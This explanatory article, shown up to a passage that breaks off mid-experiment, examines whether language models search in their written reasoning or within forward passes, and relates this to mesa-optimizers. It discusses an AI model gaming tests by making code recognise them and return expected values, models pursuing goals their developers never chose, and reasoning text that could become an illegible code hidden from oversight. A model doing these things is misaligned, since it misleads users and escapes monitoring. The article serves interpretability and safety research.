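# Search in the written reasoning of language models and search within a single forward pass

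## What counts as search, and where a language model can do it

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word or word-piece is. Since late 2024, developers have trained many such models to write out a long chain of thought, which is the text of their reasoning, before they answer. In this text the model often searches, in the everyday sense, by trying one approach, checking it, dropping it, trying another and settling on whichever passed the checks.

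In 2019, AI safety researchers gave the worry its best-known form, which concerns a different sort of search. They feared that training might produce a network that searches, without anyone intending it. The options, and the standard for judging them, would exist only as numbers inside the network, and that standard might differ from the one the developers had trained for. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Researchers now disagree about whether written reasoning fits that description, how it works together with any search inside the network, and whether it makes the hidden search more or less of a worry. Those disagreements depend on details of how a language model produces text and on how one defines search.

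### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes that list up through a stack of layers, each of which transforms it. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Each token position in the text has its own column of activations, from the embedding at the bottom to the top layer.

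Within each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a second component then processes each position separately. The network converts the last layer's activations at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ordinary software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A forward pass is one run of the layers over the text so far.

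Attention lets a layer draw only on what earlier positions computed at lower layers, a restriction that matters a great deal for search. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the computation at position *t* and layer *ℓ* can reach the state at position *t′* and layer *ℓ′* only if *t′* < *t* and *ℓ′* < *ℓ*. Suppose a model with 60 layers completes an intermediate result in layer 40 at position 500. At every later position, layers 41 to 60 can use that result but layers 1 to 40 cannot, even though the software keeps the activations in memory (the "KV cache") while the model writes. Designers accept the restriction because it lets them train a transformer on all positions of a text in parallel.

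The sampled token is the one exception. Its choice depends on the top layer, and its embedding enters the bottom layer at the next position, so it carries some of what was computed late back to the start of the stack. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses as a test case a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and activations of 2,048 numbers per position. One token from that vocabulary conveys at most about 17 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size), far less than a top-layer state of 2,048 numbers can hold. The model must use further tokens to pass on anything else the late layers computed, or else compute it again. This also limits the number of dependent steps a model can take without writing anything down.

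### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

Developers first train the network to predict human text. They adjust its weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in the text. Human text includes worked solutions, so a model at this stage can already produce some step-by-step reasoning if prompted.

A reasoning model goes through a further stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, usually many times per problem, and the program marks each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less so. If trying a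 second method and comparing the results raises the success rate, the model becomes more likely to do this, without anyone having to demonstrate it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as still a reasoning model of this kind.

In its simplest form, this training rewards the model for its result, not for describing accurately in the reasoning text how it got there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the text is therefore under two pressures, an older one to resemble human writing and a newer one to help solve hard problems. In March 2026 they judged that the older pressure still shaped the text more, but warned that this could change if developers scaled up reasoning training.

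The way models are trained gives a reason to expect the words to keep roughly their ordinary meanings. Training uses gradients, which are calculations of how a small change in each weight would change the result. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that no gradient runs back through the sampling of a token into the pass that produced it. Training can make a whole sampled text more or less likely, but it cannot finely adjust a token the way it adjusts activations. If it could, there would be much less reason for the token to mean anything to a human reader. This gives some protection, but Sheffield, Westover and colleagues allow that reinforcement learning may still make a chain of thought illegible in practice.

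### The 2019 definition and its six conditions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the definition behind the term mesa-optimizer. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function", and if that function is explicitly represented inside the system. The paper does not break the definition down further, but it is useful to consider its conditions separately because a system may meet some and fail others.

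1. *A space of candidates.* There is a range of possible outputs, plans or moves from which the result will come.
2. *Generation.* The system produces particular members of that range.
3. *Evaluation.* The system gives them scores or verdicts.
4. *Selection.* The scores decide which candidate the system acts on or develops further.
5. *An explicitly represented objective.* The standard behind the scores exists somewhere in the system, where an investigator could in principle find it.
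6. *Internality.* All of this happens inside the system.

Searching involves generation, evaluation and selection. These steps follow the pattern that NicholasKees and janus (2022) found in *Searching for Search* when they looked at standard examples such as a chess program's tree search. Evaluation distinguishes search from recall. A program that looks up the best opening in a book may play the same move as one that compares future positions, but only the second program scores anything while it runs.

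NicholasKees and janus also doubt that generating and scoring candidates captures everything worth calling search. Someone planning a long journey knows early on that it will probably involve booking a flight and getting to an airport. These constraints may rule out most possible plans without the person ever having a complete one in mind. A network could search in the same way, and an investigator who looked only for complete candidates would miss it. A looser definition risks including too much, however. An image classifier also narrows an enormous range of inputs down to one label, and few people want to call that search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. The six conditions are best treated as a demanding standard for clear cases, and a system that fails one of them may still be doing something that warrants concern.

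Internality is hard to apply to language models because it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The 2019 paper discusses chess and Go programs in which a tree search written by humans generates moves, scores them using heuristics from a trained network, and picks one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such hard-coded search might even reduce the benefit of the network learning to search for itself. A reasoning model runs in a simpler loop, a few lines of software that sample a token and feed it back, with no search procedure. The learned weights determine what to propose, how to judge it and when to stop. A search that runs through the written text is therefore internal if the system includes both the network and its loop, but not if the system is a single forward pass.

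### Mesa-optimizers, and why structure matters more than behaviour

Training is itself an optimizer by this definition. It searches through possible settings of the weights for those that do well on a training objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is also an optimizer (*mesa* serves as the opposite of *meta*, indicating optimization one level below the training process). The term refers to the whole network when the algorithm it runs is a search, not to a small agent inside it. The mesa-objective is the standard by which the model searches. Developers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to produce good results during training.

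In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave an example of how the two objectives can differ. Developers train a model on small mazes, reward it for reaching the end, and always place a green arrow there. Then they put it in larger mazes with the arrow at a random spot in the middle. The model may be very bad at larger mazes, which is a harmless failure. It may go to the end, or it may solve the maze with great skill and go to the arrow. The developers cannot tell from its behaviour on the small mazes whether it seeks the end or the arrow.

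"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines optimizers by their internal process because a system can serve an objective without searching. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a way to do that was carried out by the cap's designer. Likewise, a network that relies on well-tuned heuristics could produce the same results throughout training as one that searches. In a new situation, the heuristics may stop working while the searching network continues to competently pursue its mesa-objective. Hubinger gave a further reason for the definition in his AXRP interview, saying that estimating how likely training is to produce optimizers requires some idea of what they look like inside, since training favours some internal structures over others.

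Evidence that a model searches does not show what objective the search serves. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search provides enough structure for a coherent objective, but they admitted in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient. For example, a reasoning model that tries three proofs and keeps the valid one has searched by a standard that the task supplied. This does not show whether the model also brings a standard of its own from one task to the next, which was their main worry in 2019.

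### Four places where a search could happen

The smallest of them is a single token position, where a search would have to propose candidates in the lower layers, score them in higher layers and settle on one before the top. NicholasKees and janus point out that each layer has its own weights, so if a search needed to apply the same evaluator at layers 20 and 30, training would have to build that evaluator twice. They also mention the logit lens, a technique that extracts a provisional guess at the next token from intermediate layers. It appears to show transformers finding a candidate early and then revising it. They acknowledge that this fits a collection of heuristics as well as it fits a search by gradual refinement.

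A model can also spread work across token positions while it reads a prompt, then answer without writing any reasoning. A prompt of a thousand tokens gives it a thousand columns, one per token. Different columns could hold different candidates, and a later column could compare them. Extra columns allow more parallel work but add no layers, so the model still has to finish the comparison by the last layer.

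People use "a single forward pass" both for a run of the network that computes one column and for a run that computes many. When a model takes in a prompt, one run computes all the columns together. When it then generates text, the software reuses the stored activations, and each run computes only one new column. Sheffield and colleagues use the phrase in their main text for a run over the full length of text a model can hold, but in a footnote about computation they use it for a much smaller unit. They estimate that a pass over the full length could take ten million times as much computation as that smaller unit. A claim that a model can or cannot search "in a single forward pass" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it concerns one column or all of them.

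In written reasoning, the candidates and the verdicts on them appear as text. The model writes a possible answer, reads it back through the bottom layer, then writes an objection and reads that back too. Each token allows another full pass through the layers. The activations from earlier tokens also remain available, so the text is never the only thing passing from one step to the next. But information in those activations still only moves upward, and Sheffield and colleagues conclude that the longest chain of unwritten steps in an entire reasoning text is no longer than in one pass at full length. A model could also mix written and unwritten steps by writing down three options, comparing them only in its activations, and then writing only the name of the one it chose.

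The remaining place for search exists only in models that feed activations back into the network for further steps without first turning them into text. In the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the model's final activations become the next input and no token is sampled. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues keeps the token and blends it with the previous top-layer state. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) goes further by giving shallow parts of the network access to deeper results from the previous position. Wang and colleagues stress that their change adds no asymptotic depth to text generation, because producing *T* tokens with *L* layers already takes on the order of *T* × *L* sequential steps. That is correct for the total number of steps, but in an ordinary transformer each pass can build on the final result of the previous one only through the token it produced.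 With feedback, a long chain of steps can run alongside the text without appearing in it, and a search in that chain could propose, score and revise for as long as one in written reasoning. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that their models write shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of the working had moved out of the text.

Looped transformers are a borderline case. They send a position's activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Raschka's examples are Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications, and Ouro-Thinking, which runs 48 layers four times, for 192. Because the weights repeat, the model could use one learned evaluator on every loop instead of having to build it several times. But the recurrence stays within a token position. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*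 explains that a looped model passes nothing to later positions beyond what an ordinary transformer does, so the number of loops limits how long a hidden search can run before the next token.

The case became practical when The Information, a technology publication, reported in September 2026 that Astra is a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, treats the report as fact. Raschka considers it highly likely but unconfirmed. That reading is safer, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that reusing layers adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would. A 32-layer model that runs its layers twice takes as many layer steps between written tokens as an ordinary 64-layer model. Raschka also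 notes that reusing layers does not by itself remove the visible chain of thought, so the mechanism does not support Kahn's claim that the final answer is a looped model's only natural-language output.

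## The case that written reasoning is the clearer example of search

Anyone can make a language model search by asking it to list ten options, rate each one and pick the best. A reasoning model does much the same without being asked. People who consider this the clearer example of search can point to the candidates, the ratings and the goal in the text, whereas anyone who claims that a network searches in its activations has to infer all three. Proponents of written search can accept that hidden search occurs and still argue that written search fits the generate-and-evaluate definition better.

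### A short search for 24

In a popular arithmetic puzzle, the player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each number once. Suppose a reasoning model gets 2, 5, 7 and 9. It writes 9 + 7 + 5 + 2 = 23 and rejects this because the result is not 24. It writes 9 × 2 + 7 − 5 = 20 and rejects that too. Then it writes 7 × 5 − 9 − 2 = 24, notes that this works, and stops.

The candidates are all the expressions that one can build from the four numbers. There are 24 ways to order the numbers, 64 ways to choose the three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions, though many are equivalent. The model generates three of these and evaluates each by calculating its value and comparing it with 24. The score is only pass or fail, but a function that gives 1 to a correct expression and 0 to any other is still an objective function. Selection is also visible, since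 the model continues after each fail and stops at the pass. The objective, 24, appears in both the prompt and the comparisons.

The fit is good but not perfect. The objective requires each number to appear exactly once, but the text contains no check of this. All three candidates obey the rule, so presumably something in the network enforces it before they are written. The text also doesn't explain why the model tried these three expressions out of thousands. The second attempt was further from 24 than the first, so this trace gives no sign that the scores do more than determine whether the model continues. A better searcher would use the fact that 23 is slightly too low. Finally, reading the trace as selection at all assumes that the written verdicts make the model go on or stop. A model could in principle settle on the answer first and write the failures anyway.

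### What an unwritten solution would have to contain

Now suppose the model gets the same puzzle and immediately writes 7 × 5 − 9 − 2. It may have searched in its activations, recalled the answer from its training text, or used a rule of thumb, such as finding a product above 24 and subtracting the remaining numbers. The answer would be the same in each case. An investigator would need separate evidence for each condition to show that the model searched, as one can show for the written solution.

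| Condition | Written solution | What an investigator would have to find for the unwritten one |
|---|---|---|
| Space of candidates | Expressions in the four numbers | Activations that can represent many expressions, including ones the model never gives as its answer |
| Generation | Three expressions on the page | A representation of some rival, such as 9 + 7 + 5 + 2, while the model works on this puzzle |
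| Evaluation | A value and a verdict for each expression | A distinct quantity that tracks whether a represented candidate reaches 24 |
| Selection | The model continues after a fail and stops after a pass | Altering that quantity changes which expression the model writes |
| Explicit objective | The number 24, in the prompt and the comparisons | A representation of the target that the scoring uses, so that changing it to 20 yields 9 × 2 + 7 − 5 |
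| Internality | Disputed, because the text is also output | Met without dispute |

Evaluation and selection would be the hardest to establish. Finding the number 23 in the activations would show little, because it could be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer. To find out, an investigator would have to change the supposed score and see whether the model's choice changes with it. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the network might represent its candidates in a form nobody looked for, or narrow down the options without ever forming a complete candidate.

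A search that is hard to see is still a search, so visibility makes written reasoning the better documented example but not a closer fit to the definition. Written reasoning also has the advantage of generating and evaluating candidates in separate steps. The expression 9 × 2 + 7 − 5 is complete before its evaluation begins, and each has its own place in the sequence. A network that refines a guess from layer to layer may have no point at which generating ends and evaluating starts. Such a process might count as search under a looser definition, but it would fit the generate-and-evaluate definition less well even if researchers understood every detail of it.

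### Researchers who treat reasoning as search

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide to testing language models, defines reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in an input and those in an output, by way of intermediate concepts. In the formal version, a system starts from an input *x* and passes through states *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, until it reaches the first state *s*ₖ at which a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) succeeds. For this to be a search, the intermediate states must determine both what the system does next and when it stops, so taking several steps is not enough. The puzzle trace meets this requirement. Each state is an expression and its value, the test is whether the value equals 24, and *k* = 3.

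This definition is much looser than the one from 2019 because it doesn't require multiple candidates. Long division satisfies it, since each remainder determines the next step and the procedure stops when nothing is left to divide, but it involves no comparison of alternatives. So one can accept everything in the guide and still doubt that a given chain of thought contains search in the stricter 2019 sense.

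Nwadike and colleagues also accept that reasoning can be internal. They argue that a single forward pass struggles with a search of variable length, but much of their preference for text is practical. Outside researchers often cannot inspect the activations of the leading models, and activations are difficult to interpret anyway. They compare this to Stephen Hawking's loss of speech, which did not reduce his ability to reason but would have cut other people off from his reasoning if he had had no other way to communicate. The analogy is a good argument for measuring search in text, but it gives little reason to think the search takes place there.

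Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) make a bolder version of the case in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*. They note that textbooks print finished solutions and leave out the failed attempts. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, and the construction that does work looks pointless until one knows how the argument ends. Xiang and colleagues write the true process as *q* → *z*₁ → … → *z*ₖ → (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *a*), where *q* is the question, the *z* steps are the unpublished exploration, the *s* steps are the published solution, and *a* is the answer. They propose that models such as OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, write out the *z* steps. o1 wrote about as many tokens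 as human solutions contain on easy competition problems, and far more on hard ones.

Their account also explains why evaluation should help. For many problems, including the 24 puzzle, checking a solution is easier than finding one. Xiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and tested it at several stages. When the model gave only its most likely answer, its accuracy rose from about 20% to 40% over the training. When it could make 64 attempts and a perfect checker picked out any correct one, the final version solved close to 85% of the problems. The model could therefore already generate many correct solutions that it did not put first. A model could close this gap by learning to check its own attempts in text.

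The same team looked at what o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote on one mathematics problem. The o1 trace returned repeatedly to the same logical points. R1 often assessed its own work. Gemini tended to go back to the start, and in one case solved the problem correctly and then solved it again from scratch. A single problem cannot show how common these patterns are. Xiang and colleagues suggest that o1's training data included examples of search, which its output then resembles, but they do not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. A model that learned from records of searches might reproduce their appearance without relying on the checks, which makes it hard to identify search from a trace alone. The training experiments help because they measure whether written search improves results.

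### Training models to search in text

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a model could learn to search from written examples. They used Countdown, a puzzle like 24 but with a target that varies. They ran twelve simple search strategies on 500,000 four-number problems and wrote out every run as text, including the dead ends. Only about 57% of the runs reached the target. They then trained a small transformer from scratch on these texts, and another of the same size on optimal solutions to the same problems.

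On new sets of numbers, the model trained on messy searches solved 51.27% of problems and the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%, although the first had seen far fewer correct solutions. Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the text, which gave the searching model more chances, since it could try many paths while the other had learned to write only one. But that advantage is itself a result of search, because the model could use those chances only by leaving a dead end and resuming from an earlier point, as it had learned to do.

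This experiment also shows how much of a search the text can leave out. In one sample trace, the task is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The trace contains 31 operations, repeats the target at each position explored, and ends when 30 − 12 gives 18. It lists at most five continuations from each of these positions, with no reason given for the selection. In the original programs, a formula ranked the options, for example by how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left these rankings out of the text, hoping the model would form its own internal version and improve it with training. The text therefore included the goal test, but any judgement about which positions looked promising had to take place in the activations.

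After further training on correctness, the model solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems that the search programs it had learned from had failed on when Gandhi and colleagues built the dataset. It also solved about 4% of another 10,000 that none of the programs could solve. The positions it visited did not closely match those of any single program. These results make it harder to argue that the model was only replaying searches it had seen.

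Xiang and colleagues tried a task closer to ordinary mathematics. They trained a Llama model on sequences of up to seven attempts followed by a correct solution and a signal to stop, and then let it write up to eight solutions to each new problem. It wrote an average of 2.45 for the easiest problems and 5.84 for the hardest. These averages fit two explanations. The model may have checked each solution and stopped when one passed, in which case the checking was unwritten, because the sequences contained solutions but no judgments of them. Or it may have learned to write more solutions for problems that look hard. Accuracy rose by only 2% over the original model, which Xiang and colleagues attribute partly to a mismatch between their method and the model's earlier training.

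In both experiments, people had supplied examples structured as a search. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) instead studied training that rewards only success. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started at a similarly low level. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen's answers grew much longer and its accuracy climbed, and it finished at about 60%, against Llama's 30%. The researchers used another language model to label the outputs and found that, as Qwen's accuracy rose, it checked results and abandoned failed approaches more often, while Llama did little of either.

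This was only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues intervened. Before the reinforcement learning, they briefly trained Llama on worked examples, written by a stronger model, that contained checking and backtracking. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with only wrong final answers worked just as well if they contained the same patterns of reasoning. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one filled to the same length with meaningless placeholder tokens, left Llama at around 30 to 35%. Evidently, extra length alone did not help and correct answers were not needed. Reinforcement learning could instead build on the habit of trying, checking and going back. The evidence comes from small models and mostly from a single game, and Gandhi and colleagues expect that other tasks will favour other habits.

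One observation in this study is a difficulty for the view that written reasoning is the clearer example of search. Early in training, Qwen wrote verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it stopped writing verdicts and wrote one attempt after another until it reached the target. It was still generating candidates in text and stopping at the right one, so it must have been comparing results with the target somewhere other than in the text. This change happened under the same training that had made written search useful. As Xiang and colleagues point out, a model that predicts a search sequence accurately needs some internal mechanism of evaluation whether or not the sequence contains verdicts.

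### How often models branch, check and go back

How clear an example written reasoning is depends on how much of it has the structure of the 24 trace, and several groups in 2026 have devised ways to measure this. The scheme closest to the generate-and-evaluate definition, from *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), sorts reasoning steps into four types: propose, deduce, verify and backtrack. A proposal introduces a new approach, while a deduction only works out what the previous step implies. In the 24 trace, each new expression would be a proposal, its arithmetic a deduction, the comparison with 24 a verification, and the decision to drop it a backtrack.

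*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) separates evaluation from selection even more sharply. Its rules for labelling steps classify checking a result as verification, and turning to an alternative after a failed check as a separate act of backtracking. The distinction matters because a model can verify without selecting. If it works straight through to a solution and then double-checks it, it has evaluated the solution but has no rival candidate to choose instead. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) also uses a language model to count checks and abandoned paths separately in each chain of thought.

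An easier method is to count phrases. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) does this for a model during supervised fine-tuning, which here means further training on long chains of thought. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the original model produced no backtracking phrases. After ten training steps, these phrases appeared in its correct answers with a normalized frequency of 5.10, but were still absent from its incorrect ones. After twenty steps, its outputs were about nineteen times as long as at the start, and its accuracy had fallen from 37.5% to 14.8%. Even then, self-checking phrases were more frequent in correct answers (10.81) than in incorrect ones (1.88). Later versions did better with shorter and more controlled exploration, so a model can evidently learn the phrases of search well before it searches usefully.

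The phrases also may not track revisions at all. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) relies on a fixed list that includes "wait", "hmm" and "on second thought". The paper had not yet compared the list with human labels, and it uses the list only to compare conditions, not to count real revisions. Any figure of this type needs the same caution, since a model can write "wait" and then carry on as before, or drop an approach without comment.

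The timing of backtracking may be more informative than its frequency. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines 6,000 chains of thought that Qwen3-8B wrote on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It counts a backtrack when the model retracts a conclusion, revisits an assumption, redoes a derivation or changes its line of attack. An early, isolated correction often goes with success, while clusters of late reversals more likely indicate that further thinking is achieving little. In a good search, verdicts on earlier attempts narrow down what remains to be tried, so a model that keeps overturning its verdicts gains little from them. According to *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that reasons without writing also backtracked, switching from one settled answer to another in 32% of cases.

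For puzzles like Countdown, a better method than any of these is to have a program recompute every expression in the trace and check whether the model's verdict was right. This counts the actual candidates and correct evaluations, whatever words the model uses. It works only where candidates have a fixed form and the task has an exact test.

### Whether text counts as internal

Hubinger and colleagues define optimizers by internal structure, not behaviour, so a critic can use their definition to object to the whole case. The critic can argue that tokens are a language model's output, so a search that appears in them is a pattern in the model's behaviour, and behaviour doesn't make a system an optimizer under this definition.

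The network emits the chain of thought as output, but unlike the final answer, its main use is as input to the rest of the computation. Once the model has written that the first expression gives 23, every later pass can use that result. Similarly, a chess program that kept its rejected moves in a file and checked the file before proposing each new move would still be searching, even though the file is outside the processor.

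Hubinger and colleagues included the requirement of internal search to exclude things like the bottle cap, and a trace with candidates, tests and a stopping rule is evidence of an algorithm that a bottle cap doesn't have. Their paper also gives more support for counting written reasoning as search than its emphasis on internal structure suggests. They cite earlier research in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms as one reason to think that networks could learn to optimize. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, and nobody requires it to complete a search within a single step. A reasoning model also carries information between steps, partly in its tokens. Those tokens are readable and the software picks them by sampling, but the 2019 definition mentions neither feature.

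Written search counts as internal when the model's own learned weights run it, which excludes some systems built around a model. Developers often have a model write many solutions, score them with a separately trained verifier and return the highest scorer. This arrangement fits the pattern of generation, evaluation and selection better than any chain of thought does, but it is not a mesa-optimizer, because the developers designed the search themselves. *Satori* (2025) describes the arrangement as a "two-player system" and proposes replacing it with a single 7-billion-parameter model that has learned to reflect on its work and explore new strategies in its own text. Search is also external when a model passes the 24 puzzle to a solver program, because the program does the searching.

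However, the reply depends on the empirical assumption that later passes use the written candidates and verdicts. If later passes did not use this text, it would only be output, and the critic would be right.

### Goals that come from the prompt

Another objection is that the trace is a search but provides no evidence about mesa-optimizers. The model looked for 24 because the user asked it to. The worry about mesa-objectives concerned standards that training happened to produce and no developer chose, and a target supplied by the user seems to be the opposite.

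This is largely correct for the 24 puzzle, and the Countdown experiments provide some evidence for it. When Gandhi and colleagues tested their 2024 model on targets they had kept out of its training, search training gave a similar advantage. The weights must therefore contain a general routine for comparing a result with a target, and the target itself comes from the prompt. But the trace still counts as search, because the definition of an optimizer requires only that the system explicitly represent its objective. Where the objective came from matters to a different question, whether the model has goals that its developers did not choose.

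In most tasks, the prompt specifies much less of the objective than it does in arithmetic. Suppose a user asks a model to change a program so that its tests pass. The model writes out one change that repairs the underlying fault and another that makes the program recognise the tests and return the expected values. Both satisfy the request as worded. If the model writes that it prefers the repair because the other change would mislead the user, or prefers the trick because it is quicker, it is applying a standard that the prompt did not contain. A reader could then see in the text what the model added to the objective. A single trace could still reflect a passing interpretation of one request. To attribute the standard to the model, researchers would have to find the model using it to choose between candidates across many tasks with otherwise unrelated prompts.

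## The case that the text only records or supports a search done in the activations

Every token in the 24 trace came from a forward pass. Before the model wrote 9 × 2 + 7 − 5, a series of passes had to favour that expression over thousands of others, and before it rejected the result, some pass had to compare 20 with 24. Only the network can add or compare the numbers in the text, and it does so when it reads them. On this view, the generator and the evaluator are both in the activations, and the written reasoning at most records results of the search for the network to read later.

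Defenders of written search reply that the same is true of any computer. A chess program's processor carries out every comparison in the tree search, but no single comparison is a search, and the program still needs memory for the positions it is considering. Likewise, working out that 9 + 7 + 5 + 2 makes 23 is only one step in evaluating one candidate. To show that the search itself happens in the activations, one would have to show that the network compares alternatives before it writes any of them down. We can use the puzzle to roughly estimate how much of the choosing happens at that stage.

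### Counting the choices made before anything is written

The model wrote only three of the 7,680 possible expressions (a total that includes duplicates). Narrowing 7,680 options to three takes log₂(7,680 ÷ 3), or about 11.3 bits, where each bit halves the number of options. Choosing one of the three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. By this count, seven-eighths of the narrowing happened before the model wrote any reasoning text.

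The count is too generous, because drawing three expressions at random would also narrow 7,680 to three. The narrowing counts as selection only if the three are more likely to be correct than random expressions. For 2, 5, 7 and 9, only 8 of the 7,680 expressions equal 24, all of them variants of 7 × 5 − 9 − 2, so random drawing would take 960 attempts on average. A model that regularly needed about three attempts would be proposing correct expressions 320 times as often as chance, a gain of about 8.3 bits. After this correction, the proposals still account for most of the 9.9 bits needed to find a solution, and the written checks supply the other 1.6.

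Some of those 8.3 bits might come from the text, if reading the written verdict that 23 was slightly too low improved the next proposal. The trace shows no sign of this, but one could test for it over many puzzles by checking whether third attempts succeed more often than first attempts on puzzles of equal difficulty.

A more serious problem is that good proposals need not come from a search. A model with a good rule of thumb will propose good expressions without considering and rejecting bad ones. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a paper against treating a model's intermediate tokens as thoughts, explains how training could produce this. An external program tests the model's answers during training, and the updates gradually build the results of those tests into what the model proposes. The paper describes this as shifting the test part of "generate-test" into the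 generator. The evaluation might then have taken place entirely during training, which would make the model more like the bottle cap than a chess program. So the 8.3 bits measure how much a hidden search could be contributing, but they do not show that one exists.

The evaluator is easier to locate, because models in the Countdown experiments continued to evaluate candidates without writing down the results. Even when a model does write "too high", the network has to make the comparison before it can write the words.

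### Text as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose an account of what the text does if it is not the reasoning itself. They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. They would sensibly write down results that will be useful later. The board would not show the mental arithmetic done between resets, and it might contain private abbreviations that an observer would misread.

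They define the initial state *S*₀ as the user's input and each later state as *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ), where *M* is one run of the network and ⊕ appends the new token. Because *M* is the same function every time, any progress has to be in the growing sequence *S*.

Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first depends on all the earlier ones through the formula *C*ₙ = Σ *C*ᵢ*C*ₙ₋₁₋ᵢ, where *i* runs from 0 to *n* − 1. The program needs the first five numbers to calculate 42, but those numbers don't explain how it does so. A different program could calculate two numbers at a time and write down only one. Another could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, so that it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. This program would work just as well, but anyone who read its output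 as Catalan numbers would be wrong about all of them. Levy and colleagues think a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could be a code of the same sort.

The whiteboard analogy understates the network's memory, because a transformer can use the activations at earlier positions as well as the tokens, within the limits that attention imposes. Levy and colleagues reply, correctly, that the network could recompute everything in these activations from the tokens. Even so, an unwritten intermediate result can remain available at later positions, as if the person in the room could still see some of their old mental arithmetic. This helps the case for hidden search, because a model could keep a candidate available over many tokens without writing it.

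*State over Tokens* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiments. It shows that text could support a calculation without describing it, but not how often this happens. Levy and colleagues also suggest why private codes might be rare. Storing state in words with their usual meanings may be easiest for a model trained on an enormous amount of human language, since an elaborate code would go against that training or take extra computation.

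*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides some experimental support for the storage idea. It reports that deleting everything except numbers and symbols from the chain of thought has little effect on performance. A further test replaced whole numbers with special tokens that had no readable meaning. This worked better than ordinary text on five-digit multiplication, but worse on other problems that required storing larger numbers. The connecting prose therefore seems to matter much less than the intermediate results.

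None of this rules out search in the text. A search program also needs to store its candidates and their scores, and its memory doesn't show how it calculated them. The numbers 23 and 20 in the 24 trace could be both stored state and a record of two failed candidates. The Catalan example may make the text look less like a search than it is, because the program never rejects anything.

### Traces about the wrong maze

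If a model chooses between the candidates it writes, replacing them with candidates for another problem should ruin its answers. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on such mismatched text. The models were small transformers with about 380 million parameters (adjustable weights), trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

The written reasoning came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each square it discovers, A\* adds the number of steps taken from the start to an estimate of the steps remaining to the goal, and it always explores next from the square with the lowest total. Valmeekam and colleagues had the algorithm write out each square with both numbers. These texts contain candidates, scores and selections, so they closely fit the generate-and-evaluate definition. A program could also replay every step a model wrote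 and check whether the steps formed a legal A\* search of the maze.

One group of models learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its own search trace and correct path. A second group learned from the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with a trace from another maze. A third group learned from only the mazes and paths.

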